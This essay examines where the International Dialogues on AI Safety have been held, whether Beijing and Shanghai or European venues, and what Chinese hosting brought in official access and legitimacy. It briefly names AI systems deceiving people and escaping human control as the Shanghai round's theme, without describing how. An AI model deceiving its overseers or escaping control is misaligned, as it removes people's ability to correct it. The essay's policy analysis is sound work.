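# Holding AI risk dialogues in Beijing and Shanghai or on neutral ground

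## The five meetings and the claim about where to hold them

A scientists' dialogue is a meeting of researchers and policy experts from rival countries, who speak for themselves and aim to agree on advice to governments. The model dates from the Cold War. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to meet about the danger of nuclear weapons, and in 1957 about thirty of them gathered in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. The conferences that followed won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits them with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, among other agreements, and describes the recent meetings of Chinese and Western AI researchers as a similar effort. Gardels has an interest in these recent meetings, since he co-founded the institute that hosted one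 of them.

He is referring to the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Five have taken place since October 2023, two in China, two in England and one in Italy. The location may affect who comes, what they can discuss and whether any government listens.

Most of the companies that build the most capable AI systems are American or Chinese, but a system that helped terrorists design a pathogen, or that escaped human control, could do harm far from the country that built it. Neither government can remove that danger by regulating only its own developers, and each has a reason not to regulate them if it suspects that the other won't. Researchers from both countries can at least meet to work on the technical part of the problem, such as which capabilities are dangerous and how to test for them. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, ran the first meeting. Its staff wrote in *Leading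 Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) that the meeting was meant to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and prepare further cooperation against worst-case outcomes, up to and including human extinction.

The effect of such talks on governments is harder to establish. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, unofficial meetings informed later official negotiations, but the report's source for this is a paper whose first author, Saad Siddiqui, works for the organisation that runs IDAIS. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) gives a more specific example. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at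 Tsinghua University in Beijing have run unofficial talks on AI in national security. MacCarthy and Schonander write that these talks helped to prepare a meeting of American and Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024. That is plausible, though nobody can know what the officials would have done without the talks. The series continues alongside IDAIS and also has to choose its venues. CISS (2026) reported that more than 40 members of the two teams met in Munich in February 2026 for the fourteenth round.

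### Tracks, rules and roles

Diplomats classify talks between rival countries by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments. The United States and China now have a formal Track I dialogue on AI, with an emergency channel for incidents. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, an online discussion due on 23 November, is about this dialogue. Track II talks are unofficial and take place between people who hold no government office. In Track 1.5 talks, officials meet non-officials but attend in a private capacity, so their remarks do not commit their governments.

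The ITU classifies IDAIS as Track II, which fits most but not all of the participants. Ong Chen Hui, who signed the statement from the Venice meeting, was an assistant chief executive of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singaporean government agency, and participants like her move a meeting toward Track 1.5. The participants in Beijing and Shanghai also met serving Chinese officials, but after their own discussions. "Track II" is a fair label for the drafting itself, though it does not mean that the state was absent.

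Closed meetings often follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they heard but may not reveal who said it. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) cites the Rule as the reason remarks at a different series, the Forum for Cooperation on AI, stay anonymous. Because everyone in the room still knows who spoke, the Rule does little for a participant who worries about the other people present.

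Two further words need fixing, because press releases tend to use "host" for both. The host of a meeting is the country and the local institution where it takes place. The convener is whoever invites people and sets the agenda. Four scientists convened the first IDAIS meeting and count as the founders of the series:

- Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science;
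- Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi), also a Turing Award winner, who is a dean at Tsinghua University;
- Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, where he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI;
- Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu and founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR).

Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk worked with FAR.AI on the first meeting, then founded the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), a small organisation that has run the series since. SAIF began as a FAR.AI project and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. It is a US 501(c)(3) non-profit, or tax-exempt charity, according to SAIF's *Our mission*. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) advise organisers, drawing on research about earlier events,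 the literature on Track II diplomacy and their own experience. They call such dialogues a promising way to reduce large-scale risks, though they work on them themselves.

So the convener has stayed much the same across the meetings, while the host has changed every time. The two roles overlap in places, and SAIF has tended to find its partners among people already involved in the dialogues, even as the meetings moved between countries. One of the two local partners in Shanghai was the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, whose dean is Yao. Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), signed the statement from the first meeting in England, and five months later his academy was the local partner in Beijing. Robert Trager signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai before the Oxford initiative he directs co-hosted the London round.

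### Five rounds in three countries

Most of the dates and themes below come from the organisers' *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* (IDAIS). The London details come from Tsinghua AIR's notice in Chinese and English, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

| Round | Date | Building | Local partner | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | Ditchley Park, a country house | Ditchley Foundation | A first joint call for global coordination on advanced AI |
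| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace, a hotel | Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines for AI development |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci | Berggruen Institute | Enforcing the red lines and preparing for emergencies |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Not named by the organisers | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems and their escape from human control |
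| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

A red line here is a behaviour or capability that AI systems must never be allowed to reach. Each round has ended in a joint statement signed by some or all of those present. In Beijing, the scientists spent the first day discussing technical and governance questions and agreed on a text. On the second day they took it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI, as FAR.AI reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The Venice meeting followed the same format, but policy experts, including former heads of state, joined for the later part. In Shanghai, officials and executives from the host country again took part.

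The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, according to a press release from one of the partners, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Zhang's own institute, Tsinghua AIR, gives the same location in *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Gardels mistakenly places the meeting at Bletchley Park, probably because the names are similar and the British government held its AI Safety Summit there at around the same time, on 1 and 2 November 2023.

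The organisers made the other mistake themselves, by dating the first meeting 31 October 2023 on the IDAIS website. FAR.AI repeats that date in its overview of the series. According to the press release, also dated 31 October, the scientists met "earlier this month", and both Tsinghua AIR and the ITU give 18 to 20 October. The organisers seem to have used the date the statement came out. The meeting's date matters somewhat to the question of place, because a meeting on 31 October would look like a fringe event of the British summit. The actual meeting had ended eleven days earlier, and the partners published the statement the day before the summit.

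A smaller discrepancy concerns the start date of the Venice meeting. FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), gives 6 September, while the organisers' website and FAR.AI's later overview give 5 September. All agree that it ended on the 8th, and both FAR.AI and the organisers describe a three-day programme, so the 5th was probably the day of arrival.

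London appears to be the latest round. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), from early June, counts five rounds. As of early October 2026, there is no sign that a sixth has taken place or that SAIF has announced one. This gap of under six months doesn't show that the series has ended, since more than ten months passed between Venice and Shanghai and almost nine between Shanghai and London.

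### The claim in four premises

One simple account is that holding a dialogue in China gains it official legitimacy and attendance, in exchange for a narrower range of subjects that people can discuss openly. Official legitimacy means a government's acceptance of a dialogue, which it can show, for example, by giving permission or by sending serving officials to meet the participants. This account combines four claims, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

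1. **Meeting in China brings official recognition.** Participants met senior Chinese officials at both Chinese rounds. The premise also implies that they would have got less recognition from Beijing had they met elsewhere.
2. **Meeting in China brings people who would not otherwise come.** A long list of Chinese names at a Chinese meeting is weak evidence for this, since some of those people might have travelled to Europe if SAIF had asked them.
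3. **Meeting in China keeps subjects off the table that another venue would allow.** These cannot be the extreme risks themselves, because the organisers report that the scientists discussed existential risks from AI with officials in Beijing. The premise has to concern other subjects, or how frankly people treat the same ones.
4. **The cause is the place, and not the date, the people or the theme.**

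Each premise matters to organisers for a different reason. If meeting in China closes off no subjects, organisers lose no openness by going there. If it brings neither recognition nor participants, they have no reason to accept any loss. And if the meetings differed for reasons unrelated to location, moving the next one will not reproduce the difference.

That last possibility is the hardest to rule out. The venue effect is the difference that location alone makes when the people, date and agenda are the same. Measuring it would require holding the same meeting twice in the same month with the same guests, once in China and once elsewhere. The five actual meetings, two in China and three in Europe, differed in nearly every respect.

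The themes show how hard it is to isolate the effect of location. Participants in Venice worked on how to enforce the red lines drawn up in Beijing, and they would presumably have done so in any city. The timing of the London meeting explains its theme at least as well as the location does. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing three weeks after the London round, describe the security concerns that followed the limited release of Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. The London signatories wrote of AI systems that can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. A meeting in Beijing that April might well have taken up the same subject.

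The dates and guests also make it hard to isolate the effect of location. The Shanghai round ended on 25 July 2025, the day before the World AI Conference (WAIC) opened in the same city. The Chinese government backs WAIC, which draws officials and executives every July. The conference may have made the meetings with officials easier to arrange. If so, either the date or the place could be credited, because WAIC is a Shanghai event. The guests that year also included Geoffrey Hinton, who had won the Nobel Prize in Physics the previous autumn, and officials in many capitals would have been glad to meet him.

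Five meetings can still disprove an absolute claim, such as that nobody can talk about loss of control at a meeting in China, because the theme of the Shanghai round was AI systems escaping human control. But the two Chinese rounds cannot show how often participants held back from raising a subject, or whether they would have raised it in Venice.

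## What counts as neutral ground, and whether Britain and Italy qualify

Comparing Shanghai with Venice isolates the effect of meeting in China only if Venice favoured neither side. A third-country venue is any place outside China and the United States, such as Ditchley Park, Venice or London. Neutral ground is a third-country venue that both sides accept as favouring neither.

Three tests help to tell whether a place is neutral ground. The alliance test is whether the host state has a military alliance with one of the parties or a legal commitment to stay out of alliances. The acceptance test is whether each party regards the place as fair. The control test is who provides the room, who chooses the guests and which government issues the visas.

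A venue can be neutral by one test but not another. When Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva in 1985, they were in a permanently neutral country, and both had agreed to go there. But Reynolds (2007), in a history of summits, places the first day's talks at Fleur d'Eau, a villa where the Americans hosted, and the second day's at the Soviet Mission. The arrangement was even, but one side controlled the building each day. Solidarność's *What is the significance of the negotiation venue?*, a Polish trade union's guide for negotiators, also notes that one of the parties will have proposed the neutral place.

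### Home, away, a third place or none

In *My Place or Yours?* (Tufts Magazine, 2008), Jeswald Salacuse, a law professor and former dean of the Fletcher School at Tufts University, compares negotiating at home with travelling to the other side. Negotiators at home know their surroundings, arrange the seating and social events, and can easily consult experts and superiors. Their visitors are away from family and routine, which may lead them to rush into a deal or break off the talks. But travelling shows how much a party wants a deal and lets it learn about the other side. Salacuse gives the example of a homeowner who visits a builder's office to see whether the builder has the resources for the job.

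He is less enthusiastic about third places, which he thinks usually make sense only when the parties have no need to learn more about each other and can save time or money by meeting there. He makes an exception for serious disputes, where it may be best to get away from each side's supporters, and he grants that people concentrate better away from their daily work. He recommends meeting online for simple transactions and for parties who already know each other. Diplomats had to negotiate online during the COVID-19 pandemic. Bjola (2022) surveyed some who had done so by video and found that the medium affected the substance of the talks as well as the format.

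Salacuse suggests that parties who expect to keep meeting alternate between their headquarters. Alternating also avoids having one side always travel, which can look like weakness between rival states.

It is uncertain how much the choice of venue matters. *Home or Away?* (Berridge, 2011) considers whether a state should negotiate through the foreign embassy in its own capital or through its own embassy abroad. Berridge writes that foreign ministries always take the question seriously because the venue can affect the outcome, but that diplomatic historians have rarely shown much interest. He finds home advantage less clear in diplomacy than in sport. Some states seem as keen to negotiate abroad as others are to negotiate at home.

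Advice on Track II talks puts more weight on seclusion. *Conducting Track II Peacemaking*, a United States Institute of Peace handbook, says organisers of problem-solving workshops usually choose neutral, informal settings, often a quiet university campus or a retreat, where participants can relax and concentrate for three to seven days. Its main example is a long series of workshops between Israelis and Palestinians, whose conflict was far more bitter than any between Chinese and American computer scientists. Still, IDAIS has chosen similar settings, such as a country house at Ditchley Park and a hotel in Beijing. If seclusion is the aim, the Beijing hotel may have served as well as the English house.

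Salacuse counts access to superiors as an advantage for the home side, which can consult them between sessions. In the scientists' dialogues in Beijing and Shanghai, the visitors wanted this access too, and had come partly because they hoped to present their statement to Chinese officials.

His point about learning also applies, because Western researchers can hardly judge how seriously Chinese laboratories take safety from a meeting in Oxfordshire. But a visit for that purpose doesn't need to coincide with a round of the dialogue. In March 2026, a month before the London meeting, SAIF's chief executive Fynn Heide led a delegation to Tsinghua's College of Artificial Intelligence, where they discussed AI safety with Yao and other experts, according to Tsinghua University.

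### Ditchley Park, Venice and London

Britain and Italy both fail the alliance test. They belong to NATO with the United States and to the G7, a group of wealthy democracies that does not include China. Britain is also helping Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, a pact with the United States that Beijing opposes. Italy was the only G7 member to join China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, but it withdrew in December 2023, nine months before the Venice round.

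Western analysts tend to treat Britain as one of the sides. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) groups Britain with Canada, the United States and the EU as governments whose approach to AI rests on rights and democratic values, in contrast to China's emphasis on sovereignty, social stability and national security. Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, argued that Britain should work with China on AI safety, partly because the scientists' proposals were unlikely to reveal what "the UK or other Western actors" could do. This argument treats Britain as a rival of China, since a neutral host would not need that reassurance.

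Ditchley Park's owner, the Ditchley Foundation, also makes the venue harder to call neutral. In the press release from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, it describes itself as working towards the renewal of "democratic societies, states and alliances". In the same sentence it promises frank conversations across divides, which fairly describes the meeting it hosted, but those alliances do not include China. The release also presents the scientists' call as a prelude to the British government's AI Safety Summit, and one of the signatories, Sana Khareghani, had headed that government's Office for AI.

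None of this kept China from sending a delegation to the British summit. Chatham House counts China's participation there and at the next summit, in Seoul, as evidence that countries with different ideas of safety can still cooperate. The Chinese government may well have thought Britain a partisan venue and attended anyway, because staying away would have left others to write the communiqué.

The Italian state seems to have had little to do with the Venice meeting beyond admitting the participants. The Berggruen Institute, which provided the building, has its headquarters in Los Angeles. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' overview of the series, lists the institute's president, Dawn Nakagawa, among the signatories of the statement. Gardels, the institute's co-founder, then wrote up the meeting in its magazine, *Noema*. A Chinese participant could reasonably have regarded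 the venue as American ground. Possibly nobody minded, because a private institute has no export controls to enforce and no diplomats taking part.

The London round was less politically charged than the one at Ditchley Park. The Royal Society is Britain's national academy of sciences, the local partner was a university research group, and the organisers did not time the round to precede a British government summit. Tsinghua's report of the meeting mentions the British co-host without comment and highlights Yao and Zhang in the front row of the group photograph.

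It is harder to say which country controls the guest list and the agenda. SAIF, an American charity, ran the rounds in China too. According to the organisers' overview, it takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, so no American developer pays for the meetings. Two of the four founders work at Tsinghua. If they have a real say over the programme, Chinese scientists share control of it in London as much as in Beijing, and the venue changes only who owns the building and which government can refuse a visa.

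The European rounds therefore took place in countries that lean towards one side, and Chinese participants were willing to go there. Their attendance doesn't show whether they thought these places favoured neither side, because anyone who found a venue unfair enough to refuse is missing from the record. A Chinese researcher in Venice was the guest of an American institute in a NATO country, much as an American researcher in Beijing was the guest of a Chinese academy. If people were franker in one place than the other, the difference would be between two kinds of partisan ground, and it would not show how either compares with a neutral one.

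### Geneva and Singapore

Switzerland passes the alliance test because it is permanently neutral and has never joined NATO. Geneva also passes the acceptance test for governments, since American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI there in May 2024. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), a newsletter article, those talks led to an agreement later that year on the importance of keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. It is hard to say how much the talks or their location contributed to that agreement. Neutral ground was enough to get one meeting held, but it did not keep the talks going. The two governments held no formal discussion of AI risks for the next two years, and their agreement to resume came on one side's home ground, during President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026.

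The UN's presence also supports Geneva's claim to be neutral ground. In July 2026 the UN convened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance there, which Brookings describes as the first international forum on AI to seat all 193 member states together. The United States took part at working level. In the same week, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry, launched an initiative on evaluating AI models at a UN summit in the city. The UN and its member states control such meetings, which suits governments better than it suits thirty scientists who want to draft a text in two days. The Dialogue also won't stay on neutral ground, since its next session will be in New York in May 2027.

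Singapore is a closer match for IDAIS because it already hosts scientists. Its government ran a second international scientific exchange on AI safety in May 2026, with contributors from Fudan University in Shanghai and from Huawei, a Chinese technology company under American trade restrictions since 2019. Singapore's AI safety institute published the outcome, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, in July. It devotes a section to assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems, so it overlaps in subject with the Shanghai round. The first exchange, in 2025, brought together researchers from Tsinghua, Google DeepMind and SAIF itself.

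Singapore falls somewhere in between on the alliance test. It has no mutual defence treaty with China or the United States, but it lets American warships and aircraft use its bases. Harjani (2025) calls steering safely between the two countries the first and perhaps most daunting challenge for Singapore's AI policy, because both see dominance in AI as decisive for global leadership. Singapore also has its own interest in good relations with both suppliers of advanced AI, since it ranked seventh in the world in granted AI patents per person in 2023.

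Singapore differs most from Venice on the control test, because the state itself convenes the meeting and publishes the result. Its officials have also taken part in the other series, IDAIS. Kwok-Yan Lam, executive director of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, signed the IDAIS statements in both Beijing and Venice, and Ong Chen Hui signed in Venice. Their signatures do not commit Singapore, but they suggest it would be a well-disposed host for a round. The drawback is that it would have its own view of what the statement should contain.

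IDAIS has never used a venue that comes close to passing the alliance test, which leaves a gap in the evidence that closer reading cannot fill.

### What Chinese writers have said about these places

Chinese writers seem to have published very little on whether Ditchley Park, Venice, London, Geneva or Singapore suited them as venues. The closest material is the commentary around the May 2026 Beijing summit, which AI Safety in China collected and summarised, but none of the summaries mentions where talks should take place.

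The writers care more about the terms of the talks than the venue. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argued that China would not accept being absorbed into risk-assessment or compliance frameworks that the United States had defined alone, and that global AI governance must include the countries of the Global South. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS wanted to take the Chinese-American consensus on nuclear weapons to the UN and extend it to other nuclear powers. His colleague Xiao Qian asked for narrow technical exchanges, such as work on safety evaluation. These arguments bear on the control test because they concern who writes the rules. They might be a reason to prefer a UN city to an English country house, but that is an inference, and the writers were discussing talks between governments.

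Where Chinese experts choose to speak is slightly better evidence than commentary. In early 2026 the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, who had signed the Venice statement, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. A month earlier, at Davos, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a revival of the official dialogue. Chinese experts evidently found it worthwhile to speak in both Germany, a NATO member, and Switzerland, which is outside the alliance. But both events also draw large audiences of Western officials, which is a good reason to go whether or not the location is neutral.

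### Laboratory experiments on home advantage

Most advice about venues comes from experience, but Brown and Baer (2011) tested it experimentally in *Location in negotiation*. In three studies, they assigned participants to negotiate as the resident of an office, as a visitor to it or on neutral terms. The negotiation was distributive, meaning that one side's gain was the other's loss.

The residents did not really own the offices they negotiated in. According to *Can “making yourself at home” turn you into a better negotiator?*, a blog summary of the procedure, the researchers took each resident to a private office beforehand. The residents wrote their names on a board outside, chose a chair, put up posters and postcards, filled in their schedule on a whiteboard, used the computer and kept the key. The visitors waited elsewhere and were told that they would negotiate in their opponent's office,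 which the opponent supposedly had for an unrelated task.

Residents got between 60 and 160 percent more value than visitors, according to Baer in *Playing hardball in negotiations*, a press release from his university, Washington University in St. Louis. If the two parties were splitting $100, the resident would get about $62 at the low end of that range and $72 at the high end. Residents did better than parties in the neutral condition and visitors did worse, which suggests that both hosting and visiting affected the outcome. Confidence seemed to explain part of the gap. *Negotiation Logistics*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, adds that the advantage vanished when visitors first built up their confidence, for example by recalling negotiations that had gone well.

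It is safer to rely on the direction of this result than on its size. The 60 to 160 percent range is very wide and comes from a press release, and the journal abstract gives no sample sizes. The same two researchers produced all three studies, and independent replications are hard to find. It would be remarkable if a few posters and a borrowed key had so large an effect elsewhere.

It is unclear who counts as the resident at the IDAIS meetings, because Brown and Baer manipulated a sense of owning a room, and nationality played no part in the design. The Beijing round met in a hotel rather than anyone's office. The Venice round met in a house run by the Berggruen Institute, whose president was among the signatories. On a strict reading of the experiment, he had the clearest home advantage at either meeting, though he is American and the meeting was in Italy. On a looser reading, a familiar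 language and city would also give Chinese participants an advantage in Beijing, but the experiments did not test that.

Scientists also differ more in confidence than the word "visitors" suggests. Geoffrey Hinton is unlikely to need to recall past successes to feel confident speaking in Shanghai. Chen Xin, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich who signed the statements at Ditchley Park and in Venice, might have more reason to hesitate, wherever the meeting was held.

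The larger difficulty is that the result Brown and Baer measured, a larger share of a fixed sum, has no direct counterpart in a joint statement. Scientists who write one are looking for claims they can all accept, and a sentence that reassures a Chinese signatory need not disadvantage an American one. Anyone who dislikes the final text can decline to sign it, so a confident host can't simply push through wording that is worse for the guests.

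Some drafting decisions still burden one side more than another. The Ditchley Park statement recommended mandatory registration of powerful models, including open-source copies. Such a rule weighs more heavily on a company that gives its models away than on one that sells access to them, and if most of the open models came from one country, its researchers would have a reason to resist. A participant who felt like a guest might give way sooner on such a clause.

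Researchers can measure how far a visitor gives way on a price, but they can't tell from a published statement whether a visitor decided not to raise a subject or nobody thought of it. An experiment closer to AI risk dialogues would ask mixed groups to write a joint statement, some in one side's office and some in a neutral room, after each member had privately listed the points they wanted to make. The researchers could then count how many of the visitors' points anyone raised.

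## What official legitimacy means and what Chinese hosting brought

A government can accept a scientists' dialogue in four ways. It can permit the meeting, let serving officials talk to the participants, endorse the dialogue publicly, or use the participants' ideas in its own policy. These do not always happen together. A ministry may use an idea without acknowledging its source, and a city leader may be photographed welcoming a famous visitor without changing any policy. Meeting in China could therefore bring access to officials without affecting policy.

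Permission is the easiest of these to establish and the least informative. Both Chinese rounds went ahead openly, with well-connected Chinese institutes as local partners, so the authorities at least did not object. This means more in China, where international conferences need official approval, than in Britain or Italy, where a private group can meet without it. But the Chinese government also seems to have been content for people to attend the European rounds. Fu Ying and Wang Zhongyuan, the director of BAAI, both signed in Venice, and they would probably not have gone if Beijing had wanted to keep its distance from the series.

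### Officials at each round

The Chinese rounds stand out more for access. The following account draws on the organisers' accounts of the first four rounds and Tsinghua's two reports on London.

| Round | Outsiders who heard the proposals | Person named |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | None reported | None |
| Beijing | Senior Chinese officials and company heads | Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI |
| Venice | Policymakers and other experts | Mary Robinson, former president of Ireland |
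| Shanghai | Senior Chinese officials and technology executives | None |
| London | None reported | None |

The organisers did not name any serving official or ministry at either Chinese round, so "senior" could mean a minister or the head of a municipal bureau. According to IDAIS, the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. FAR.AI's announcement has nearly the same sentence, so the two count as one account, from people who wanted the meeting to succeed. The officials may have asked for anonymity, which would be reasonable, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge how much the meetings mattered.

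The organisers in Venice could name their most prominent guest, Robinson, because she no longer held office. Robinson, who had also been the UN's human rights chief, both heard the scientists present the statement and signed it, so she was as much a participant as a recipient. Another signatory, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, was a former California Supreme Court justice who now ran the Carnegie Endowment. Such people know how governments work and can call ministers, but they cannot adopt a policy. Ong Chen Hui, from Singapore, was the only signatory who was clearly a serving government official.

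The London signatories addressed their recommendations to states in general and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. Neither Tsinghua AIR nor Tsinghua University mentions any official receiving the text. SAIF may have sent it to several governments afterwards, as organisers of such statements usually do, but that would not amount to a meeting with officials.

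Contact with serving Chinese officials does seem to come with Chinese hosting, since organisers who reported unnamed officials in Beijing would presumably have mentioned any who came to Ditchley Park or Venice. The Beijing round is better evidence than the Shanghai one because it took place in March 2024, four months before the World AI Conference, so the conference cannot explain why officials attended. The gain is limited to the Chinese government, however. No serving American officials are reported to have met the scientists at any round, and the European venues do not seem to have made such meetings more likely.

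### The meetings with Chen Jining and Long Teng

Two officials can be identified because they met Geoffrey Hinton and the authorities published accounts of the meetings. On 24 July 2025, the third day of the Shanghai round, Hinton met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the 24-person Politburo, one of the Party's highest bodies. Yao, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a senior adviser to Microsoft, also attended, according to Concordia AI's newsletter about the conference, *Special Edition* (2025). Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, had no reason to play down what the dialogue achieved, yet it lists the meeting with Chen separately from IDAIS.

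The city presented the meeting as part of WAIC. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) describes Chen's visitors as experts attending the conference and does not mention the dialogue, which was in session that day. The city's weekly log of its leaders' foreign contacts, Shanghai Municipal Government's *Recap* (2025), describes them the same way. The guest list also suggests a link to WAIC, since all four men spoke there, while Schmidt and Mundie did not sign the IDAIS statement.

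Hinton's fame is another explanation. He was the one in the official photograph, and Concordia AI believes this was his first visit to China, although he had signed the Beijing statement the year before. Shanghai was also used to receiving people like him. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025), the guests that July included 12 winners of the Nobel Prize, the Turing Award and similar honours. Chen would probably have received Hinton even if he had come only for WAIC.

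IDAIS may still have played a part, because it may be the reason Hinton went to Shanghai. He was 77 and had spent two years warning about AI, and he might well have made the long journey for a closed discussion with other worried scientists, then agreed to speak at the conference nearby. If so, the dialogue helped to bring about the meeting, even though the city credited WAIC. It is unclear which invitation came first.

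The second official was Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, who met Hinton during WAIC with colleagues from his ministry. The dialogue was over by then, so WAIC is a likelier reason for the meeting than IDAIS. This meeting may have mattered more for policy than Chen's, because the Ministry of Science and Technology is one of three bodies that have shaped China's AI rules, along with the Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

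Chen outranks Long, but he runs a city. He has a large say in Shanghai's AI spending and its regulation of local pilots, and much less obvious influence over national rules. He does have a link to national policy through his seat on the Politburo, which held a study session on AI in April 2025. The official summary of that session warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". If Chen attended, he heard about the dangers of AI there three months before he heard about them from Hinton.

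What they discussed is only partly known. Concordia AI quotes Chen as saying that Shanghai combined scientific innovation with "safety governance", and the guests as replying that progress had to be balanced with safety. The city's English account leaves out that reply and has the guests praising Shanghai's progress in innovation, industry and governance and hoping for the "healthy advancement of AI". Long told Hinton that China attached great importance to both development and safety, and Hinton answered that AI must remain under human control. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control in more detail, as he did in his speeches, but adds that neither official summary lists the risks discussed.

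A private warning may not have added much. On 26 July Hinton publicly told the conference that AI was like a tiger cub, which makes a charming pet until it grows up. Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking leader, gave the opening speech there. A closed meeting lets an official ask questions he would not ask on a stage, but nobody outside the room knows whether Chen or Long did.

Chen may have been one of the senior officials to whom the scientists presented their statement, although nothing in the city's account suggests that he received it. The organisers could equally mean other, unnamed officials.

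### Public endorsement

No Chinese official seems to have endorsed IDAIS by name in public. The enthusiasm in Beijing was a private reaction that the organisers reported. There is also little reason to think the Shanghai statement influenced Li Qiang's speech when he opened WAIC the day after that round. He called for AI to remain under human control, which is close to what the scientists had just signed, but Concordia AI found his main messages very similar to those of his speech a year earlier.

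Chinese news media reported the round, but some treated it as part of WAIC. In *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, an article for the financial news outlet Yicai, Jin (2025) wrote that the "Shanghai Consensus", as Chinese media called the statement, took shape during WAIC and was the first global call to keep AI under human control. It had taken shape before WAIC, and the signatories in Beijing and Venice had made much the same call in 2024. Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* correctly reports that Hinton signed before his conference speech. Jin's timing error is small, but readers of the article would have credited WAIC with the statement, which shows how easily a dialogue held beside a state-backed conference can lose its separate identity.

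The London round received warm publicity in China despite being held abroad. Tsinghua AIR published the whole statement in Chinese and English, and the university published its own report a week later. Tsinghua is not a ministry, but Singer and colleagues point out that Chinese university presidents are generally Party officials and that research priorities follow national goals. Tsinghua would hardly have publicized a meeting that the leadership disliked.

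### Traces in Chinese policy

Use of the scientists' ideas would be the most valuable kind of recognition, and the hardest to prove. No Chinese government document seems to cite IDAIS. Several later developments resemble what the scientists asked for, and some of the same people worked on them.

The closest case is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions that describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and other countries. It debuted in February 2025 alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Fu Ying wrote at the time that it had government support. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, a director at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, became the first official to confirm this publicly. The association's exact relationship with the government remains vague. In mid-2025 it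 seemed to have no budget or staff of its own, and it did not test models.

Singer and colleagues single out four people behind the association: Yao, Fu Ying, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. All four had signed the IDAIS statement in Venice five months before the association's launch. Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute co-hosted the launch event. The document the association presented there mentions, among earlier steps towards cooperation, "various consensuses formed within the scientific community". This seems to refer to the IDAIS statements, though the document does not name them.

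The wording overlaps too. In Venice the scientists wrote of the need to "build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines" and to set early-warning thresholds, as Gardels reproduces the text. These thresholds were levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. The association's English document proposes to "establish scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" and to set early-warning thresholds for systems that could be catastrophic. The Chinese version includes the word "further", like the Venice text, but mentions only early warning, not thresholds. The overlap does not prove a link, since two groups with the same members would naturally use the same phrases, but it is better evidence than a sequence of dates.

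The matching sentences also come from Venice, which counts against the view that Chinese hosting made the difference. They build on the Beijing red lines, so the Chinese round contributed to the content, but the same people could have drafted those red lines elsewhere.

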